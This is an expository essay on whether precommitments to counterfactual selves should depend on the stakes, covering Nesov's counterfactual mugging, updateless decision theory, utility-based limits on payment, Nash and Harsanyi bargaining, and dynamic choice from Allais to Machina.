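# Should precommitments to counterfactual selves depend on the stakes?

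## Paying for a branch that did not happen

A precommitment is a step an agent takes in advance to fix its own later conduct, such as signing a contract with a penalty clause. Often the person who has to honour a precommitment also benefits from it. A borrower who pledges a house, for example, has already received the loan by the time repayment is due. In a smaller and stranger group of cases, the person who has to honour the commitment gets nothing for it, and would have benefited only if a chance event, such as a coin toss, had gone the other way. The version of the person who exists only in the course of events that did not happen is called a counterfactual self.

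Under some theories of rational choice, the agent should pay in these cases because the arrangement as a whole looked good before the coin landed. Views differ on whether this reasoning holds however high the stakes are. On one view, the agent weights every gain and loss by its probability and pays whenever the total is positive, whether it owes $100 or nearly everything it owns. On another, the possible selves are like parties to a bargain, who can refuse terms that would ruin them.

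### Nesov's case

Most of the discussion centers on one thought experiment. Vladimir Nesov posted it under the title *Counterfactual Mugging* on 19 March 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

1. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. You know nothing about this yet.
2. If the coin lands heads, Omega works out what you would have done had it landed tails and had Omega then asked you for $100. If you would have paid, Omega gives you $10,000. Otherwise you get nothing.
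3. If the coin lands tails, Omega comes to you, explains the whole arrangement and asks for $100.
4. The coin has landed tails. Omega is standing in front of you, and you either pay or keep your money.

Paying brings nothing in return, because the toss is over and Omega will never come back. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so that even under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs somewhere, practically no copy of you sees heads. Some readers tried to avoid the problem by supposing that Omega predicts by simulation, in which case the person facing the request might be the simulated one, earning $10,000 for somebody real. *Precommitting to paying Omega* (topynate, 2009), a reply that appeared the next day, rules this out by stipulating that Omega predicts without simulating anyone.

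The puzzle is slightly older than its name. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a version by Josh von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given the beggar a penny.

Each way the toss could turn out, with everything that follows from it, is a branch. Tails is the paying branch, in which Omega asks for money, and heads is the receiving branch. Before the toss the two are equally likely, so an agent who would pay can expect, on average,

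0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

If Omega is infallible, an agent who would refuse can expect $0. If Omega instead predicts payers and refusers alike with accuracy p, paying has the higher expected value when (2p − 1) × 10,000 exceeds 100, which is true for any accuracy above 50.5%.

If you knew of the game before the toss, you could follow Nesov's suggestion and sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega its $100. Paying would then be the cheaper option. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two meanings of binding oneself. One is having an extra act available that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan, as the contract nearly does. The other is having the willpower to form a plan and carry it out. Nesov's case rules out a contract because you hear of the game only after the coin has landed. According to LessWrong's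 reference entry on the problem, people generally agree that an agent who can precommit should do so, and they disagree only about the agent who did not.

### Choosing actions and choosing policies

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible observation. The only two policies that matter in Nesov's case are to pay or to refuse if Omega asks. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before making its observations, here one half each for heads and tails.

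An updateful agent updates its beliefs on what it observes, then picks the action that looks best by those beliefs. Once it hears that the coin landed tails, it gives heads a probability of zero, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and keeps the money. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by its prior and follows it whatever it later observes. It knows that the coin landed tails, but it still gives heads a probability of one half when it calculates what to do, so it pays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) identifies choosing a policy before observing anything as the first of two ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and under which the agent pays. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) divides the change from updateful to updateless into two parts: the agent chooses a decision rule instead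 of a single decision, and it stops conditioning on what it has observed.

According to topynate, the case feels like a trap because the two calculations differ. Before the toss, the agent's expected utility includes terms for the worlds in which the coin lands heads. After the coin lands tails, those terms drop out. An agent can therefore strongly want to be bound to pay until the result is announced, and then not want to pay, without having made a mistake at either time.

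This structure does not require a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a card game that is equivalent to Nesov's problem. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. So an Alice with a low card gives up 25 cents by hiding it, and the 75-cent gain goes to the Alice who would have drawn a high card.

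The fact that somebody loses in this case bears on whether the stakes should matter. In a variant by Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. An agent who pays ends up $9,900 richer in both branches, so no self makes a sacrifice for another and a limit would protect little. In the original, the whole gain goes to a self that, as *Two Types of Updatelessness* puts it, the person deciding no longer even believes in.

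The other feature, which the same post stresses, is that the claim of higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet exactly one of the two, refusing is the better policy when the chance of meeting No-mega is above about one third. Nesov replied that the commitment covers only the exact situation he described, which excludes No-mega from the example. An agent that has to choose its policies in advance for a whole life can't exclude the odd possibilities in its prior this way.

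### What grows when the stakes grow

People raised the stakes within hours of reading Nesov's post, but their versions do not all test the same thing. "Sensitive to the stakes" can mean three things.

In sense (a), the cost and the reward grow by the same factor, so the reward stays 100 times the cost. Omega asks for $100,000 instead of $100, and would have paid $10 million instead of $10,000.

In sense (b), one branch has far more at stake than the other. In the original case, the receiving branch already has more at stake. One reader reversed the amounts, so that Omega would have given you $100 only if you were someone who would hand over $10,000 after tails. On a fair coin that policy loses $4,950 on average, and nobody would agree to it beforehand. Yet the self who sees heads and gets nothing would still wish to have been a payer. So regret in the receiving branch, which several readers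 gave as the reason to pay, cannot be the whole reason. Another reader replied that being a payer is a good policy even with these amounts if Omega asks for the $10,000 only once in a billion encounters and otherwise gives $100 to those who would pay.

"Bomb*" is a much harsher example of sense (b). *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* adapts it from a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if Omega predicted that you would take it, and holds a live bomb if Omega predicted that you would not. Omega errs once in 10²⁴ cases. You see a bomb in the left-hand box. The policy of taking that box whatever you see spares you the cleaning in nearly every branch, but burns you to death in one branch out of 10²⁴.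 Judged by the probabilities before you look, it is the better policy unless burning to death is at least 10²⁴ times as bad as hours of cleaning.

In sense (c), the cost grows relative to what the paying branch owns, even if Omega's terms stay as Nesov wrote them. Paying $100 is a nuisance for someone with $100,000 in the bank, but it would leave someone whose last $110 has to cover a week's food with only $10.

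The first attempts to raise the stakes increased the loss and the reward together, and changed other things too. In one commenter's version, Omega asks you to murder 15 people, and would have explained how to build friendly artificial intelligence had the coin come up differently. The next proposal set the destruction of the observable universe against ten such universes filled with everything humanity would want. In that case, the branch where Omega makes its demand loses everything it has. In both cases, the harm also falls on people other than the one deciding. Someone may refuse to kill 15 people because of a rule against killing, so the refusal tells us little about what one self owes another.

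Some replied that at such stakes you are more likely to have gone mad than to have really received the offer from Omega. That is a good reason for caution in real life, but it concerns what to believe. It no longer applies once the example stipulates that Omega is honest and you are sane, though an example that uses money is a cleaner test.

### How much concave utility already rules out

The Omega cases so far have stated all the stakes in money, but an agent's utility, which measures how much it values an outcome, need not be proportional to money. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) gives the test for paying as 0.5 × U(−$100) + 0.5 × U(+$10,000) > 0, where U is the utility of the change in the agent's money. For most people, utility in money is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal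 gain raises it. Concavity could make an agent refuse large demands even without a special rule about counterfactual selves.

Simple algebra shows how strict a limit it sets. Suppose an agent has wealth W. If the coin lands tails, Omega makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for an amount d. If it lands heads, Omega gives r times d to an agent who would have paid after tails. In Nesov's case d is $100 and r is 100. A payer ends with W − d after tails and W + rd after heads, while a refuser has W either way.

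Suppose first that utility is linear in money, which makes the agent risk-neutral about money. Paying changes its expected wealth by

½ × rd − ½ × d = ½(r − 1)d.

This is positive whenever r exceeds 1, whatever the size of d, and a larger demand then makes the policy more attractive. Such an agent would give up all its money in the paying branch for a reward of $1.01 per dollar in the other.

Now let utility be the logarithm of wealth, the form that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Under it, doubling one's wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Paying is the better policy when

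½ log(W + rd) + ½ log(W − d) > log W,

which is the same as (W + rd)(W − d) > W². Multiplying out and dividing by d leaves

d < W(r − 1)/r.

| Reward per dollar demanded (r) | Largest demand worth paying, as a share of wealth | The same for an agent with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | about 1% | about $990 |
| 2 | 50% | $50,000 |
| 10 | 90% | $90,000 |
| 100 | 99% | $99,000 |

Ordinary expected utility theory therefore limits how much an agent should pay, but at Nesov's odds the limit is very loose. An agent with logarithmic utility and $100,000 would pay any demand up to $99,000. At that point it has $1,000 left after tails and $10 million after heads, and the hundredfold fall cancels the hundredfold rise. In the original case, such an agent should pay the $100 if it owns more than about $101. Logarithmic risk aversion therefore can't explain why a person with a few thousand dollars would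 refuse Omega, so that person must be objecting to something else. The limit matters more at poor odds. If Omega asks for $100 and would have given only $101, the agent needs more than $10,100 before paying makes sense.

The limit is lower when utility curves more sharply. If utility is −1/wealth, the same steps give d < W(r − 1)/(2r), half the logarithmic limit. That agent will never pay half its wealth or more, however large the reward in the other branch. The largest payment an agent will commit to therefore depends a good deal on its aversion to risk.

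In the formula, d and W matter only through their ratio, so the logarithm sets a limit in sense (c), the cost relative to what the paying branch owns. If Omega's demand, Omega's reward and the agent's wealth all grow a thousandfold, the answer does not change. If the demand and reward grow together but wealth does not, the agent eventually refuses, solely because the demand becomes too large a share of its wealth. Lopsided stakes, sense (b), enter only through r, and a bigger reward in the receiving branch loosens the paying branch's limit.

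### What concavity leaves open

All of this curvature comes from converting money to utility, so there is none when the stakes are already measured in utility. If Omega demands something that takes 100 units of utility from one self and would have given the other self 10,000, an agent that maximises expected utility by the prior complies. It also complies when the figures are a million and a hundred million. The same holds for goods that have no obvious exchange rate with wealth, such as a life, once the agent has assigned them a utility.

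In the comments on topynate's post, published the day after Nesov's, topynate and brianm disagreed about whether such precommitments should depend on the stakes. brianm compared Omega's game to nuclear deterrence. Retaliation after an attack kills millions and saves nobody, but an enemy who foresees it will not attack, and the only sure way to pass every test of resolve is not to be bluffing. topynate agreed that the habit of acting as one would have liked to precommit is worth having, but doubted that it should have "unbounded utility". At some point, topynate thought, sticking to an earlier plan stops being worth it, and 15 murders was well past that point. brianm answered that the principle's value has no limit, though a human being's ability to carry it out does, and would hardcode the terrible act if there were an easy way to do so and the trade looked good in advance.

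brianm thinks refusing at high stakes is a weakness of will that a better-built agent would not have. topynate thinks the limit comes from the agent's own values, but gives no method for finding it. Later proposals have looked for one. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in 2025, chooses a policy by bargaining among the hypotheses in a prior. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* lets Omega repeat its demand on the same toss, so that a series of small payments can have the same effect as the single large payment above. An expected-utility maximiser with concave utility in money already has a reason to refuse a demand that would take almost everything. The question is whether anything else should limit what it gives up for a self that never existed.

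## Bargaining and choice behind a veil of ignorance, 1950 to 1981

People who bargain can refuse terms under which they would lose too much, so bargaining theory is a natural place to look for a limit on what one possible self gives up for another. The mathematician John Nash devised the standard bargaining formula. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the opposing method, adding up everyone's utilities. Both wrote about separate people, and part of their disagreement looks different when the parties are versions of one agent.

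### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two parties, such as an employer and a labour union, who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's tastes, and asked how much each should expect to get.

The feasible set contains every pair of utilities the two parties could get from an agreement. The disagreement point is the pair they get if they don't agree. Nash took the feasible set to be convex, meaning it includes every point on the straight line between any two of its points. This is true whenever the parties can agree to a lottery, since a coin toss between two agreements gives each party the average of its two utilities.

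Nash then set conditions that a settlement should meet. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, list them as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an agreement if another feasible one would give both of them more.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same when the parties swap places, both gain the same amount.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
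- Invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility scale does not change the agreement.

Only one settlement meets all four. It is the feasible agreement, better than disagreement for both parties, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. This is the Nash bargaining solution. Each factor is one party's gain, and if either party gains nothing the product is zero, however well the other does.

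The invariance axiom reflects how economists measure utility. They infer it from a person's choices among lotteries. These choices show how much the person wants one thing compared with another, but not whether they want it more than somebody else does. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the choices. In Nash's formula, multiplying one party's utility by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

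A plain sum of utilities does not have this property. Suppose Ruth and Sam have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Ruth's utility equals her dollars, and Sam's equals the square root of his. Maximising the sum gives Sam 25 cents. If we multiply Sam's utility by 10, which does not change his preferences, he gets $25. If we multiply it by 20 instead, he gets the whole $100.

The disagreement point, however, affects the outcome a great deal. If Ruth and Sam both had linear utility and nothing to fall back on, they would get $50 each. If Ruth instead had an outside offer of $40 that she could take if the talks failed, she would get $70, which is her $40 plus half of the remaining $60. Each extra dollar in her outside offer moves 50 cents from Sam to her, even though she never takes the offer.

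A party can also gain by making the other side's fallback worse. Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, gives an example under a closely related rule for splitting money. If you acquire an option that you don't care about and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it. So anyone applying a bargaining formula to possible selves must first specify what happens to each self without an agreement, and that choice may decide the result.

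### Why the more cautious party gets less

Given Sam's square-root utility, and with both parties getting nothing if they fail to agree, the Nash solution maximises x√(100 − x), where x is Ruth's share in dollars. Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − x = x/2, so Ruth gets $66.67 and Sam gets $33.33. Sam's concave utility makes him risk-averse, and he would accept $25 in place of a coin toss for $100 or nothing. His risk aversion costs him almost $17 compared with an even split.

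At an even split, Ruth would accept about a 2% chance of a breakdown to get one more dollar, because a dollar is 2% of what she stands to lose. Sam would accept only about 1%, because his utility rises more slowly than his money. Ruth can therefore press harder. At the Nash solution, both would accept a 1.5% chance for one more dollar.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version of this in 1981. If a more risk-averse person takes one bargainer's place, the opponent gets more. Rausser and Simon restate the result for two parties who divide a fixed amount, with concave utilities and with breakdown as the worst outcome for both. The same is true under the main rival to Nash's solution, which *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives from different axioms. This solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained,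 so Ruth gets about $61.80 and Sam about $38.20.

The result requires the newcomer to be more risk-averse over the whole range of outcomes. Rausser and Simon show that it fails if the comparison leaves out the worst ones. A person can be more averse than someone else to every gamble except those that risk a breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. So Sam bargains weakly because he fears ending up with almost nothing. The result also depends on how Nash modelled bargaining. Osborne modelled it as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in, and found that a more risk-averse opponent can leave you worse off.

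Another condition, which matters more for coin tosses, is that an agreement in the cases above gives each party a guaranteed amount. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that are themselves lotteries and may leave a party worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse party then has to get better terms to compensate for the risk.

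For example, suppose Sam has $100 and joins Ruth in a venture that depends on a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Sam loses $50. If it lands heads, the venture makes $300, which they divide as agreed beforehand. Ruth risks nothing and has linear utility. If Sam's utility is also linear, the Nash solution gives him $175 of the $300. If it is logarithmic, he gets about $191, or $16 more because he is more cautious. Before the toss, Omega's arrangement also carries a chance of leaving the agent worse off than having no arrangement, so the 1981 result does not show that a cautious agent would get poor terms.

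### The weights inside a bargain

Choosing the largest product looks very different from adding up utilities, but on a convex feasible set the two are closely related. Measure each party's utility as its gain over disagreement. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains at the Nash solution, and h₁ and h₂ the gains under any other feasible agreement. The parties could switch to a lottery that gives them the other agreement with a small probability ε and the Nash solution otherwise. The product of their gains would then be

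g₁g₂ + ε[g₂(h₁ − g₁) + g₁(h₂ − g₂)] + a term in ε².

For small ε the last term hardly matters. Since g₁g₂ is already the largest possible product, the expression in square brackets cannot be positive. Dividing it by g₁g₂ and rearranging gives

h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ ≤ 2.

The left-hand side equals 2 at the Nash solution, so the solution also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each party's weight is one over its gain at the solution. If the formula raises the gains to the powers p₁ and p₂ before multiplying them, the weights become p₁/g₁ and p₂/g₂.

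Nash used the same inequality to prove that the axioms require maximizing the product of the gains. He rescaled the utilities so that both gains equal 1 at the point that maximizes the product, then enclosed the feasible set in a larger, symmetric one where no pair of gains adds up to more than 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution for the larger set gives each person a gain of 1. That point is also in the original set, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is the solution there too.

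Nash's paper illustrates the weights with an example. Bill and Jack have nine goods between them and no money. In the best bargain Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so Bill's weight is 1/12 and Jack's is 1/5. Each good goes to the person with the higher weighted utility for it.

| Good | Original owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Bill's utility ÷ 12 | Jack's utility ÷ 5 | Final owner |
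|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

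Suppose that Jack's pen breaks before they meet. The pen was worth 10 units to Bill, so he has much less to gain. In the new Nash solution, Bill gives Jack the book, the bat and a 75% chance of the whip in exchange for the toy and the knife. Each gains 4.5 units, so their weights are now equal, and Bill keeps the ball. Neither values the ball differently than before. Bill gives it up in the first bargain only because he is getting the pen.

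If the weights had been fixed from the start, losing the pen would not have changed what happened to the ball. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but may still cooperate. He shows that they reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. In a single choice, a bargainer can therefore look just like someone who maximises a sum with suitable fixed weights. The two choose differently when the options change, because the bargainer's weights change too.

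The two methods also differ when the stakes rise for only one side. If every gain on both sides is a thousand times larger in utility, neither method's choice changes. If only one side's gains are a thousand times larger, someone with fixed weights will demand far greater sacrifices from the other side. Under Nash's formula, the larger gains get a proportionally smaller weight, so the agreement stays the same and one party cannot get more out of the other just by having more at stake.

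### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi thought that moral judgements do need to compare one person's utility with another's. His argument first appeared in two pages by Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*. Suppose you must choose between two ways of running a society without knowing who in it you will be. You have, in Harsanyi's later words, "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance, after a similar idea of John Rawls's. With n people, your expected utility is

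(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

which is the average utility in the society. If you are rational, Harsanyi argued, you will choose the society with the highest average. You will accept a large loss for one person whenever the others together gain more.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added a theorem that does not need the veil. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries, and society's, follow expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is (Epstein and Segal 1992, *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*). Social utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

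Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the main step with fruit. In one arrangement, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a fruit they like or both get one they dislike. In another, the toss decides which of them gets a fruit they like, while the other gets one they dislike. Each person has a 50% chance of a good fruit either way, so both are indifferent between the arrangements, and society must be too. Under expected utility theory, society values each arrangement at the average value of its two possible results. If pleasing neither counts as zero, pleasing both must therefore be worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone.

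The theorem does not fix the weights, so, as *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out, it allows some people to count for more than others. Assuming an equal chance of being anyone makes the weights equal. Whatever the weights are, they do not depend on how much each person stands to gain, whereas Nash's do.

Averaging utilities is also different from averaging money or well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare a pair of people with 5 units of well-being each to a pair with 10 and 0. Both pairs have the same total well-being, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal pair has the higher total utility, about 4.5 against 3.2. For this reason, the economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown that we should maximise total well-being. That conclusion also requires showing that utility rises in proportion to well-being.

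Concavity thus helps the worse-off person when we maximise total utility, but it can hurt that person in a bargain. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility, one with $100 and the other with $10,000, are dividing another $100. Maximising the sum of their utilities gives all of it to the poorer person. The Nash solution gives that person only about $45.50, because failing to agree would hurt the poorer person more. Bargaining therefore may not provide a limit on sacrifices that protects a self with very little.

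### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that society's preferences follow expected utility theory. In his example, which Epstein and Segal retell, a government has one indivisible good to give to either of two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

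Harsanyi's assumptions rule this preference out. The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. So if society is indifferent between giving the good to A and giving it to B, it must also be indifferent between either option and the toss.

Epstein and Segal recall a case in which lives were at stake. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot.

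Ranking the group's options by Nash's product leads to Diamond's conclusion that the coin toss is better. If the good counts as a gain of 1, giving it to A has a product of 1 × 0 = 0, and so does giving it to B. The coin toss gives each of them an expected gain of one half, so its product is one quarter. Anyone who ranks options this way must give up the independence axiom for the group, even if each person obeys it.

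Harsanyi replied in 1975 by asking why an official lottery should be any fairer than the natural one that already gives people different talents and circumstances at birth. If a new lottery always made things fairer, we should want to redistribute people's genes at random. Also, once A has won the good in a coin toss, the case for a toss looks the same as it did before, so the government should toss again and never hand the good over.

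Epstein and Segal answer that the government should take the first toss into account. B has had a fair chance and lost, so A and B no longer have equal claims. This seems right for Diamond's case, but it means that the best choice now depends on what could have happened but did not.

In their example, a planner wants to maximise the product of two people's utilities and has one unit of health and two units of money to give out. Health is worth 10 units of utility to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. If the first person wins the health, keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A planner who starts afresh after the toss will therefore break the plan.

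To keep to it, Epstein and Segal have the planner maximise

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

after the toss. The 12 and the 2 are the utilities that the second and first person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. A planner who adds up utilities does not need this correction. The original plan has a total of 14 and the revision only 13, so this planner has no reason to change course.

### When the parties are possible selves

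Three things change when the parties are possible selves of one agent: the selves may share a utility function, only one of them is actual, and none of them can leave the negotiation.

A shared utility function removes one reason for using Nash's formula. The invariance axiom makes sense for Ruth and Sam because their choices give us no way to compare their utilities. The selves who see heads and tails can have the same values and the same scale, so we can meaningfully say that one loses less than the other gains. Harsanyi's argument also applies more literally, because an agent waiting for a fair coin to land has an actual equal chance of ending up in either branch, while nobody ever had an equal chance of being Ruth or Sam. In Nesov's case, however, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it again has to imagine the equal chance.

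The appeal to fairness is weaker when only one self is actual. In Diamond's example, B still exists after losing and can complain of not having had a chance. When a coin lands tails, no one exists in the heads branch to complain. This could be a reason for the actual self to ignore the other's interests, or a reason to think of one agent facing one gamble, as Harsanyi's chooser does, instead of two rival claimants.

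Nash's formula covers only bargains where both parties can gain. In the original counterfactual mugging, the self who sees tails loses $100 and gets nothing back. If refusing is the disagreement point, no payment leaves both selves better off, so the bargain fails even when Omega asks for one cent. A bargaining theory that supports small payments but not ruinous ones therefore needs different parties, a different disagreement point or a longer series of games.

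Finally, possible selves never meet, so they cannot negotiate or break off negotiations. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, supported his solution with both axioms and a model of how the parties negotiate, but only the axioms can apply to possible selves. Nash's original problem also assumed that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. Omega's prediction breaks this assumption, since being an agent who refuses after tails costs the self who sees heads $10,000. Refusing is therefore more like choosing a policy for both selves than like breaking off negotiations.

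Treutlein runs into the same difficulty with distant agents who cannot communicate. They never bargain, so it is unclear what would count as a failure to agree. A commenter on Diffractor's post suggests using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the failure point, but adds that nobody observes this when the parties agree. For possible selves, one candidate is what each would do as an updateful agent. That choice gives the self who sees tails a right to keep its $100 unless it gets something in return. Someone who averages over the branches would deny that it has this right.

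## Keeping to a plan after it has turned out badly, 1986 to 2013

The self who sees tails is in much the same position as anyone who made a sensible bet and lost. Long before Nesov's post, economists and philosophers argued about whether such a person should carry on with the plan, using examples of lotteries, harvests and threats instead of Omega. Many of them wanted a person's later choices to match the earlier plan, which economists call dynamic consistency. *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria, 2016) describes it informally as choosing tomorrow what you would pick for tomorrow if you had to decide today.

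In ordinary gambles, an expected-utility maximiser has this property. Someone whose preferences violate the independence axiom may lack it, and may want to abandon a plan midway even though nothing unexpected has happened.

### A plan that comes apart halfway

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation of independence in 1953. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) discusses a version in which you choose a lottery and somebody then draws one of 100 tickets.

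| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| B | nothing | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| C | £2,400 | £2,400 | nothing |
| D | nothing | £2,500 | nothing |

In repeated experiments, people have tended to prefer A to B and D to C. B carries a small chance of getting nothing when you could have had £2,400 for certain, and most people would bitterly regret that. With C or D you will probably get nothing anyway, so a slightly lower chance of winning seems worth accepting for a bigger prize.

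Independence rules out this pair of preferences. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 35 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other 34 tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

Now suppose you face C and D in two stages:

- The ticket is between 35 and 100 (66% chance). You get nothing.
- The ticket is between 1 and 34 (34% chance). You then choose between
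  - £2,400 for certain, and
  - a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of £2,500 and one chance in 34 of nothing.

Planning to gamble amounts to choosing D, and planning to take the £2,400 amounts to choosing C. You prefer D, so you plan to gamble. Then you learn that the ticket's number is between 1 and 34. The £2,400 is now certain if you take it, so your reason for preferring A to B is a reason to take it.

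You could avoid this by preferring the gamble at the second stage, but then the same problem would arise with A and B. If tickets 35 to 100 paid £2,400, you would plan to take the certain money, but when you reached the same choice between £2,400 and the gamble, you would gamble. Someone who has Allais's preferences and considers only what can still happen must abandon one of the two plans.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

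Suppose you own lottery C. A dealer offers to swap it for D if you pay £1. If the ticket is then between 1 and 34, the dealer will let you pay another £1 to exchange the gamble for £2,400.

A naive chooser always picks the plan that looks best at the moment, without predicting any change of mind. It pays £1 to swap C for D, and if the ticket is low, it pays another £1 to swap back. Compared with keeping C, it ends up £2 worse off if the ticket is low and £1 worse off if the ticket is high.

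A sophisticated chooser predicts that it will want the £2,400 later, and considers only plans that it will carry out. It sees that buying D would just leave it with C and less money, so it keeps C. The dealer makes no money, but the chooser never gets the lottery it prefers. It would pay somebody to hold it to the gamble.

A resolute chooser pays £1 for D and turns down the second swap. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Resolute choice lets the chooser carry out the plan they wanted without paying for a contract or a lock. But if the ticket is number 1, the chooser gets nothing, having refused a guaranteed £2,400 moments earlier.

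If these three had all heard of Omega's game before the toss and planned to pay, only the resolute one would hand over the $100 after tails. But resolve alone doesn't settle Nesov's original case, because the agent hears of the game too late to have made a plan.

The conflict in Nesov's case also has a different cause. It affects even agents whose preferences satisfy independence, because Omega makes the reward after heads depend on what the agent would do after tails. In Allais's lotteries, what the agent would do with a low ticket doesn't affect what a high ticket pays.

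### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denied that people who violate independence must consider only what lies ahead. Someone who faced a 66% chance of getting nothing, and escaped it, has still borne that risk. In Machina's view, the person has consumed the risk, and it is still relevant to later choices, just as having eaten dinner can be a good reason to turn down another one.

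The choice between £2,400 and the gamble then differs between the two versions, because only in the first have you just escaped a large risk of getting nothing. You can gamble in that version and take the money in the other without breaking a plan, so the dealer cannot sell you the second swap. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* gives the general result that earlier and later choices always coincide if later preferences take account of the risks already borne. Epstein and Segal's planner applies the same approach to fairness by keeping track of what each person would have had if the coin had landed differently.

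The economist Paul Samuelson had taken the opposing view in 1952. A coin that lands heads cannot also land tails, so he saw no reason why the choice for heads should be "contaminated" by the choice for tails. The philosopher John Broome later asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this conflates the claim that only what actually happens matters with the claim that the value of what would happen in one case does not depend on what would happen in another. The first does not imply the second, and they do not think rationality requires either. One of their examples is Diamond's preference for a coin toss, which reflects the thought that the loser could have won.

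Machina's argument offers limited support for paying Omega. For someone who cares about past risks, it could make the choice after tails match the choice before the toss. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't value past risks in themselves, so it would need another reason to pay. If later choices follow earlier ones, the agent pays whatever it would have agreed to before the toss, so only its earlier preferences can limit the amount.

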